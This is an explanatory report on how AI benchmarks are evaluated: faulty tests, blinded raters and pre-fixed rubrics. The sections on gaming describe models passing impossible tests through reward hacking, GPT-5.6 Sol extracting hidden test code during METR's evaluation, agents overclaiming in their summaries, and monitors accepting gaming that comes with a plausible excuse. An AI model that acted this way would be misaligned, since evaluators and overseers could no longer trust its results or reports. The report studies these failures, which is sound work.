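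Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the problem description doesn't mention, a model that solves the problem from the description will fail, while one that reproduces the fix from its training data will pass. The more such tests a benchmark has, the more its top scores measure whether models have already seen the answers.

A model can also find answers during the evaluation itself, even if the problems were removed from its training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

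### Checkers that accept empty work

Other agent benchmarks have similar faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven failed on *outcome validity*, meaning that their checks could give the wrong verdict. Seven failed on *task validity*, which requires that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

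Their most striking case is τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for airlines and shops. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should refuse, and it passes if the database is unchanged. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes these tasks too. Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent on the airline tasks and it scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o that could look up bookings and read the rules.

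Other checks had different weaknesses:

- WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, used a model judge that accepted an empty reply as correct where the key said "N/A".
- SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, did not fully separate agents from its tests, so an agent could score 100% without completing a single job.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, tried many random numbers as input but never changed the size or layout of the data. It overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
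- OSWorld, which tests the use of a computer, relied on live websites. Their owners redesigned them, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in one section and lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 points.

The OSWorld tasks had worked when the benchmark came out, so a test that is sound at release may not be sound a year later.

Zhu and colleagues turned these findings into the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. Its items include whether the developers verified the answer key, cut agents off from it, reset the environment between tasks, wrote a reference solver to prove the tasks are possible, and compared scores with suitable baselines. They applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web software. One of the benchmark's checks relied on a trace in a log that could appear without a successful attack. Security experts confirmed that repairs guided by the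 checklist reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

A developer can run the do-nothing agent in an afternoon. If it scores well above zero, some of everybody else's score is free too.

### Systems that exploit the check

The tests for τ-bench have faults that don't depend on which system is being tested. *Gaming*, also called reward hacking, depends on the system as well, because it means the system passes the test without doing the task. Training can produce this behaviour because it reinforces whatever passes, whether or not the task was done. A prompt that stresses passing the tests can also cause it, with no further training.

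A system can game a test without intending to. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a program from 1998 that evolved ways to land a simulated aircraft. It produced a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero, which earned a perfect score.

When an agent games the tests, the false-pass rate in the calculation above depends on the agent as well as the tests. Suppose the agent still gets 300 of 1,000 patches right, but gaming raises the share of bad patches that pass from 10% to 30%. Then 495 patches pass, and 58% of those are correct. The score rises by 14 percentage points even though the number of correct patches hasn't changed.

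To measure how often a model does this, someone normally has to read each passing solution and decide whether it is real. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They take tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and alter the tests to contradict the task description. If a function should return 4, an altered test might pass only if it returns 5. They tell the model to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that is wrong. Any pass therefore counts as gaming. For the SWE-bench version, they keep only the 349 tasks where the original human fix and an empty patch both fail the altered tests.

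GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed expected value. More capable models generally gamed the tests more often, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also gamed easier tasks more often than harder ones, which suggests that they don't do it only when a task is too hard for them.

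Stricter instructions reduced gaming much more on the short problems than on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 gamed the tests on 92% of the contradictory short problems under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was wrong. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt reduced the rate from 66% to 54%.

These percentages measure gaming on impossible tasks, so they don't show what share of ordinary passes are fraudulent. Most benchmark tasks can be solved honestly, and a model that games an impossible one might do the others properly. The label is also open to some dispute, because a programmer who sees a test and a description disagree may reasonably suspect that the description is out of date. Zhong and colleagues' explicit instructions remove most of that excuse but perhaps not all of it, since a model can misread a long task.

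Developers now publish similar rates in system cards, the documents that report a model's tests before release. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems without a warning and 20.0% when the prompt warned against it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. All Things How gives 45% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, which means it gamed the problems as often as Opus 4.6 without a warning but much less often with one. On impossible computer-use tasks, a warning reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

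These cards and ImpossibleBench use different tasks and prompts, so ranking all the rates together would be a mistake. The counts can also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than three months after publishing it.

### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not obtain its main result from a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model gamed the test. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test material as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

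METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with such runs:

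| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Every row uses the same runs of the same model, yet the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. By Transformer's comparison, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

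Each rule assumes what the model would have done if it had not cheated, which nobody observed. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed, which underrates a model that could have done the task without the shortcut. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded, and METR considers the result far outside the range its tasks can measure.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated makes the estimate too high if the model cheated mostly where it was stuck, because the remaining runs are the ones that went well. Random cheating would not cause this bias. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the estimate's upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

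Even the lowest figure, which counts detected cheating as failure, may be too high because METR may have missed some cheating. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, indirect evidence that had become more useful for this purpose than the executable results.

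OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The case shows that someone has to decide what counts as a pass before a program can count the passes. Part of METR's definition, the use of a disallowed strategy, requires a person to interpret the rules. Suppose the web shop's agent copies a repair that another programmer made to the same fault last year in a different branch of the code. The tests pass, and a manager would probably call the copying sensible, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can find and fix bugs would not. An evaluator can at least write the rule down before seeing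 the results and, as METR did, publish the score under each reasonable alternative.

### What the remedies miss

Hiding the tests is the most direct defence. When Zhong and colleagues did so, models' pass rate on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero. Performance on the ordinary tasks also fell, because models program less well without tests to run. Letting the model read the tests but not change them restored most of that performance, but the model could still write code that satisfies only the tested cases. Giving models the option to stop and ask for a person was very effective with OpenAI's models, reducing GPT-5's pass rate on the impossible tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

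Hiding a test from the system being evaluated does not fix errors in the test. SWE-bench hid its tests from the start, but they still rejected good patches and passed ones that models had memorized. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs show that a capable agent may also gain access to hidden material that the evaluator has not properly isolated. Repairs fix only the faults that someone notices, so a repaired benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified can still contain others.

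**Separating the agent from the scorer.** *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes tasks in which agents try to improve published machine-learning results. The working agent has no access to the final test data. A second agent calculates the score with a standard program, so the first agent's code doesn't affect it, and a third reads the record of every run for signs of gaming. This procedure closes shortcuts that a pilot study exposed, but a more capable agent might find others.

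**Review of transcripts.** A transcript records the commands an agent ran, the files it read and often its written reasoning. It is a better guide to what the agent did than the agent's closing summary, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues found unreliable in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). But transcripts are long, so evaluators often have a model review them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, model monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming on short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

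The monitors tended to miss gaming that came with a plausible excuse. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program prefer a new setting to an outdated one. The altered test required the reverse, and the model complied, explaining that this preserved compatibility with older code. The monitor, which was from the same model family, accepted the explanation. If monitors mainly catch clumsy gaming, then training a model until they raise no more alarms could leave only the skilful kind. METR has a related worry that future models showing fewer signs of misbehaviour might simply have learned to avoid detection.

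An evaluator can check a test's verdicts by drawing, say, 100 passes and 100 fails at random and having people examine them. In the example that opened this section, they would find about 20 bad patches among the passes and two good ones among the fails. The evaluator needs both samples to estimate both error rates and correct the score. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that a model often failed, so it gives little idea of how many passes were false.

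A sample of this size can measure common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of the passes come from gaming, 100 random passes will include none of them 37% of the time. The auditors also make mistakes. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories the agents assigned in only 74% of cases, and the correct categories for the rest are not obvious.

Evaluators can mix a few impossible tasks into a benchmark as controls. Any pass on one of these tasks must be false, so it shows that something is wrong with the agent or the check without anyone reading a transcript. The controls can't identify which passes on ordinary tasks are false, and they reveal nothing about false fails. They also depend on the model treating them like the other tasks, because a model that recognises a control could behave well on it and still game the rest. METR observed that GPT-5.6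 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

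## Blinded human raters: what blinding removes and what it leaves

People have to check samples of what the tests accept and reject, and judge whatever no test can measure, but their verdicts can depend on things other than the work. In the web shop, a maintainer who distrusts coding agents may look harder for faults if she knows an agent wrote the patch, while a manager who has just paid for the agent may look less hard. Blinding withholds the information that causes such differences. Raters have to be blinded before they score because, as *Blinding in Clinical Trials* points out, no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias afterwards.

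### What to hide from a rater

| Hidden from the rater | Bias this removes |
|---|---|
| Which person, company or model produced the work | Favour or prejudice based on reputation |
| Whether a person or a model produced it | General attitudes to AI, and assumptions about the effort involved |
| What the evaluators hope to find | A tendency to decide doubtful cases for the expected winner |
| Other raters' scores | Conformity, which makes raters agree more than their own judgements would |
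| The order of production | The assumption that a later version must be better |

Hiding one of these does not hide the others. For example, a maintainer may know that a model wrote a patch without knowing which model. "Blinded" therefore means little unless the evaluators state what they hid and from whom. Medicine has had the same problem with "double-blind", which different researchers use for different arrangements.

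Blinding can also remove useful information. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a patch may check for calls to nonexistent functions, a mistake models sometimes make. If the company only wants to decide whether to accept this patch, it should probably tell her who wrote it. But if it wants to know whether the agent or its own programmers write better patches, she has to examine both with the same care, which is harder when she knows who wrote each one.

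### A protocol for the web shop

Suppose the company wants to compare 100 patches from its agent with 100 that its programmers wrote for similar bugs. Someone who won't rate the patches replaces the authors' names with random codes and keeps the key. They also delete dates and comments that mention a tool, and run every patch through the same formatting program, because spacing habits might reveal the author. Rewriting all the comments in one style would hide the author better, but it would also change what the maintainers are supposed to judge.

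Each rater then gets the patches in a different random order. If the agent's patches all came last, tired raters might judge them more harshly or less carefully, and this effect would look like a difference between authors. When raters compare patches in pairs, a coin toss decides which one they see first.

The raters work alone and record their scores before they talk to each other. Two maintainers who discuss a patch first will agree more often, but their agreement is then poor evidence that their scores are reliable.

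After recording a score, each rater guesses whether a person or the agent wrote the patch. (Asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues.) A rater with no idea will be right about half the time, and over 200 patches luck alone can easily produce anything from 43% to 57%. If a rater recognises a share r of the patches for certain and guesses the rest at random, then

accuracy = r + (1 − r) / 2, so r = 2 × accuracy − 1

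An accuracy of 60% would mean that the rater recognised 20% of the patches.

That calculation assumes that guesses do not depend on quality, which is often false. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of art made by people and by AI, found that people who see no labels tend to credit the works they like to human artists, whatever the real source. Suppose a maintainer does the same with code, attributing every good patch to a programmer and every bad one to the agent. If 70 of the programmers' 100 patches and 50 of the agent's 100 are good, she will be right about the 70 good human patches and the 50 bad agent patches. Her accuracy is again 60%, even though she judged only quality and did not recognise any author's work.

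In this example, dropping the patches whose author she guessed correctly would leave only 30 bad patches by programmers and 50 good ones by the agent. It is safer to keep all the patches, report how often the raters guessed right for each source, and ask them what gave the author away. A rater who mentions a phrase the agent often uses has probably recognised the agent, while one who says only that the patch was well made may not have.

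### Evidence from medicine

In some randomised trials, a blinded assessor and an unblinded one both judge the same outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) reviewed such trials in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. They had usable results from 21 trials with 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes required a good deal of judgement. The team members who scored each trial for possible bias were also blinded, working from copies in which colleagues had blanked out any comparison between the two kinds of assessor.

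The review compares treatments using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number for whom it succeeded. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a lower ratio means a more effective treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' and got 0.64 on average (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were therefore 36% lower on average, which exaggerated the treatments' benefit. The result ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across individual trials, but the unblinded assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the 21.

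The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and many of their disagreements cancelled out. Reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in a trial would have removed the difference between their results. In a hypothetical trial, a blinded assessor records bad outcomes for 20 of 100 treated patients and 30 of 100 controls, so the odds ratio is (20/80) / (30/70) = 0.58. An unblinded assessor who favours the treatment records six of the treated patients' bad outcomes as good, which lowers the odds ratio to (14/86) / (30/70) = 0.38. The second ratio is 0.65 times the first, about the exaggeration in the review, yet the assessors agree on 97% of the patients and have a kappa of 0.92. High agreement between raters of AI systems therefore doesn't rule out a bias towards one of the systems.

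The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards the treated groups, where they counted 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors, than towards the control groups, where they counted 18% fewer. Experts can show this bias too. In an often-cited trial on multiple sclerosis, plasma exchange had a significant effect only in the assessments of neurologists who knew which patients had received it, but Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that this result was inconsistent over time and may not be typical.

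A companion review from 2013 covered outcomes that assessors score on a scale. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports the review's result as an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, so the bias alone could make a useless treatment look slightly effective.

A much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), later did not find the effect. Known as MetaBLIND, it compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials in the same meta-analyses that did not, or that did not make clear whether they had. It included 397 trials with subjective outcomes judged by an observer. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), which means no average difference, a result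 that surprised Moustgaard and colleagues.

Both results can be right, because the comparisons differ. When a blinded and an unblinded assessor rate the same patients, differences between trials cannot distort the result. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may have differed in more than blinding. For example, trials that imitate everyday practice may be less likely to blind their assessors and also less likely to find a large benefit, which would hide any exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Some trials also lose their blinding midway or describe it badly, so they may be put in the wrong group, which pushes the measured difference towards zero. These explanations are not fully convincing, because, as Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge, most differences between trials should make blinding look more important than it is. Trials that blind their assessors also tend to be better designed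 in other ways.

The two studies also covered different kinds of treatment. Of the 21 trials with both kinds of assessor, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, whereas 65% of the trials in MetaBLIND tested drugs. Few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be ones where the researchers expected bias. The two studies' intervals also overlap for ratios between 0.86 and 0.96, which correspond to an exaggeration of 4% to 14%.

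There is only weak evidence that blinding matters more when the outcome leaves more room for judgement. Among the trials with two assessors, the exaggeration was larger for clearly subjective outcomes (a ratio of 0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), but the trend was not statistically significant. MetaBLIND found no such trend.

*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, pooled both kinds of study. It concludes with moderate certainty that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits, based on comparisons within trials, and with low certainty that they may, based on comparisons between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible, and the case for it seems at least as strong in AI evaluation. An average across all of medicine includes many assessors with no stake in the result, while a developer who rates its own model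 against a competitor's has an obvious stake. Blinding a text is also much easier than blinding a surgical trial.

### Labels that name an AI author

The effect of a label is easier to measure for text than for surgery, because the same text can carry any label. *Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for an "AI penalty" compares different works by people and by AI, so differences between the works could explain the result. To avoid this, its experiment used two short pieces of fiction from a single AI system and randomly assigned each reader a version labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or unlabelled. The paper suggests that readers who learn that a machine produced a story in seconds infer that little effort went into it, and might enjoy it less for that reason.

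*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and chose the better example of a given style. Some participants saw no labels, some the true labels and some swapped labels. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time (95% interval 52.1% to 58.5%). With labels, they favoured whichever passage had the human label. The measure of bias was the difference between how often they chose the AI passage when it carried Queneau's label and when it carried its own. The bias was similar in size in two repetitions, one with neutral wording and one that credited "an award-winning AI". The unlabelled preference for the AI passages was small enough that a label effect of six percentage points would reverse it, and an evaluator who showed the labels could then report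 the wrong winner.

The penalty seems narrower for online content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made people rate the content as less accurate but had limited other effects.

The effect also depends on what else the rater sees. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered readers' trust only if they believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. Other studies summarised in the paper show that when only some items carry a warning, the unlabelled ones gain credibility. An evaluation that contains only AI work might therefore find no penalty, even though raters would mark the same outputs down beside human work. Labelling half the items doesn't solve this, because it changes how people read the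 other half.

Most of this research concerns casual judgements of stories, profiles and online content. A label may have less effect on a professional who checks the totals in a spreadsheet, because she has better evidence than the author's name. The neurologists' assessments are a reason not to rely on that. Model judges can also react to labels. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no significant penalty for papers that declared AI assistance, but some evidence of a penalty for papers by AI agents or authors.

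### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent attempt to use blinded experts on a large scale. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, the researchers chose the five occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital.

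Professionals wrote the tasks based on work they had done. They needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. On average, they had 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's own finished work. Each went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one task, in which an audio technician has to make a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor a touring band needs.

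OpenAI published 220 of the tasks as a "gold subset" and reports its main results on these. Other experts from the same occupation received the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three graders judge each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

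Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it is not comparable with GPT-5's 39.0%, which counts only wins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard reports both measures.

The expert graders often disagreed. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. By this measure, agreement among the experts was 70.8%. OpenAI trained an automated grader based on GPT-5, and its agreement with the experts was 65.7%. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader as only five points worse than a human expert.

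The raw figures are flattering, as raw agreement usually is. Two graders who picked a winner by tossing coins would score 50%, and two who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%. Measured from these baselines, the experts covered 34–42% of the distance to perfect agreement and the automated grader 23–31%. The grader therefore achieved two thirds to three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. (These are rough figures, because the true baseline depends on how often graders gave each verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa poorly suited to ordered scores, but a weighted version of it exists for that purpose.)

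Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, whose work the graders could most easily distinguish from the experts' work. The automated grader agreed less with the human experts about capable OpenAI models, which may be a sign of self-preference. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and OpenAI still recommends using human experts.

A second round of grading gives another indication of how noisy the ratings are. New experts reviewed a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings and called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the expert's. The rating categories mention the model's work and the first grader's decision, so these experts apparently knew which work was the model's. Some of the disagreement may also be legitimate, since two good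 technicians can want different things from a stage plan.

Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of the benchmark with newer models, which can browse the web and run commands. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with an Elo rating of 1,866, calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 27 points, so the order of these three means very little. Elo ratings place models relative to one another, so they don't show how often the leaders would beat a human professional, which the original benchmark was meant to measure. Artificial Analysis derives the ratings from "blind pairwise comparisons", which could be made by humans or models, so readers can't tell from that description what kind of evidence the ratings are.

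### What blinding does not cure

Raters can recognise a model by its style even when its name is removed. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the content, and they acknowledge that experts may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders may also get better at recognising a model's habits as they judge more work, so it makes sense to report how often they guess the model correctly early and late in a study.

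People who judge long or expert work are tempted to check only the surface. GDPval's gold tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and graders spent an average of 109 minutes judging a task for the first time. That is a lot of time by the standards of AI evaluation, but not enough to redo the work. Obvious faults may therefore count for more than faults that take an hour to find. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 stood out for accurate calculation and following instructions. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its work and look at its own pages before submitting raised its win rate by five percentage points. It also removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. These results don't prove that the graders were superficial, because clients do care about appearance, but it is unclear how many wrong numbers the graders missed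 in tidy tables.

Blinded raters can also be misled by a fluent explanation of faulty work. Suppose the web shop's agent explains clearly and confidently that its patch locks the order before taking payment, when it actually does so a moment too late. A blinded maintainer reads the same explanation as an unblinded one, and may rely on it more because she can't weigh it against the author's reputation. METR's maintainers, who judged patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, faced the same risk. An evaluator can measure this weakness by planting errors in a few outputs. If the raters find 12 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing a substantial share of the natural ones too.

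Random order spreads the effects of fatigue across all the systems, but the resulting mistakes still make real differences harder to detect. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and language models can label text together, had annotators work through more than 10,000 items. A later review found that they had missed some labels a model caught, including "vegetarian" for an Italian comment that a dish didn't look vegetarian. It is unclear whether fatigue caused these omissions, but they are the kind of slip one would expect in long routine work. Giving each item to several raters helps with such slips, but not with errors that all the raters tend to make.

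To save effort, many projects have a model label each item first and ask a person to correct it. This causes *anchoring*, a pull towards whatever answer a person sees first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' answers shifted towards a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, though it cautions that specialists might be less affected. Hiding that the suggestion comes from a model would not help much, because the suggestion itself causes the anchoring.

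Anchoring is especially harmful when the corrected labels become the answer key for testing models. Suppose a model and unaided raters would agree on 70% of items. If raters who see the model's suggestions first adopt them on half of the remaining items, agreement rises to 85%, and the same model appears 15 points more accurate.

In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's output, and an expert then reviewed the items where the two differed. This gives every item an independent human judgement, and the model's output can still reveal omissions. But nobody rechecks the items where the annotator and the model made the same mistake.

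## Rubrics fixed before the outputs are seen

Blinding stops raters from favouring an author they recognise, but somebody still has to decide what counts as good work, and may do so after seeing the results. Suppose the company compares two agents, A and B, and blinded maintainers score every patch for correctness, length, speed and comments. The manager then breaks the scores down by agent and finds that A's patches are shorter and B's have better comments. If she already prefers A, she may honestly believe that the company needed short patches. The maintainers' blinding doesn't prevent this, because she chooses the criterion after they have finished scoring.

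An evaluator who picks criteria after seeing the outputs will often find a significant difference by luck alone. If two agents are equally good, and each of ten independent criteria has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, with points or pass conditions, that raters use to score outputs. Evaluators *freeze* a rubric by fixing and dating it before they see the outputs to be scored, and by disclosing any later change. Readers can then tell which criteria came before the results.

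### Declared outcomes in clinical trials

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. A heart trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and cholesterol. Researchers who wait until the end to choose the primary outcome, the one that decides whether the trial succeeded, can choose whichever improved. *Preregistration* means declaring the primary outcome in a public register beforehand.

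Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
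| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported success in nearly half of the trials. Some of those other benefits may have been real, but readers could not have distinguished them from chance findings.

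This is still a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials, and Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. They found evidence against some rival explanations. For example, later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the Institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials.

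A change in the kind of outcome measured doesn't explain the fall. In the study's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only four of the 25 later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can usually change more easily than the number of deaths. Among the trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes, though, the number with a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The timing raises a stronger doubt about whether registration caused the fall. Twelve of the later trials had their first funding before 1997, when the law that created the register passed, so they can only have registered after they were under way.

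Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones and, contrary to its hypothesis, found no lower share of positive results in the preregistered studies. Those studies had larger samples, which help to detect real effects, so extra true positives may have hidden a fall in false ones. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* notes that registered reports, which a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the results exist, tend to have fewer positive findings. Their reviewers hold the researchers to their plan. I suspect a declared plan helps most when somebody checks the final paper against it, and the same is probably true of a frozen rubric.

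### Building and freezing a rubric

The work starts with *development examples*, outputs that resemble the ones to be scored but are not among them. The company might take 30 old patches, some by agents and some by programmers, and have two maintainers write down why they would accept or reject each one.

Their first list will contain criteria such as "The patch handles repeated payments properly". One maintainer would pass any patch that blocks the second click. Another would fail a patch that also blocks a customer whose card the bank declined and who wants to try again. Three narrower items remove most of the doubt:

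1. When a customer clicks the payment button twice within two seconds, on the website or in the phone app, the shop charges the card once.
2. When the bank declines a payment, the customer can try again immediately.
3. The code that detects a repeated payment is in one place on the server, and both the website and the phone app use it.

Each item either passes or fails. The company can turn the items about double clicks and declined cards into tests, so a reader has to judge only the location of the code. Splitting a vague criterion often shows that parts of what looked like a matter of opinion can be tested by running code.

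The weights also need to be set before anyone sees the outputs. Suppose agent A's patch meets items 1 and 2, and agent B's meets items 1 and 3. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, A scores 5/6 and B scores 4/6. If the company swaps the last two weights, B wins, even though the criteria and verdicts are the same.

Next, people who did not write the rubric score the same development examples separately. Where their scores differ, the company rewrites the rubric item and tries it on examples that the raters have not discussed. If a model will do the scoring, the company also has to compare its scores with people's. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, measures agreement between two physicians on 50 cases before comparing its automated grader with them. The physicians' agreement shows how much agreement one could reasonably expect from the grader.

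It helps to decide in advance how closely an automated grader must agree with human experts. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had no part in writing the rubrics checked 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts. The stated rule accepts the automated grader if its agreement score reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. An explicit rule is better than none, but the second condition is too generous because small studies have wide intervals, so a grader could pass because the researchers tested it on too few answers.

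The company then dates and publishes the rubric with its weights, the instructions to raters, the exact version of any model that will apply it, and a rule for unclear cases. If publication would help the agents game the scoring, the company can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that anyone with the file can recompute but that doesn't reveal its contents. After scoring, the company releases the file so that readers can confirm it hasn't changed.

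### Three rubrics in use

| | Who wrote the criteria | How many | Who applies them | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | Median of 12 per answer in one reuse | GPT-4.1 | Macro F1 of 0.71 |
| PaperBench | OpenAI engineers with an author of each paper | 8,316 | o3-mini | F1 of 0.83 |
| VERA-MH | Clinicians and developers, with outside comments | 30 in the version tested | Language models | Alpha of 0.81 |

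The last column contains different statistics on different tasks, so it does not rank the graders.

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries created HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. GPT-4.1 decides whether a chatbot's reply meets each rubric criterion. To test this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on whether replies met a criterion.

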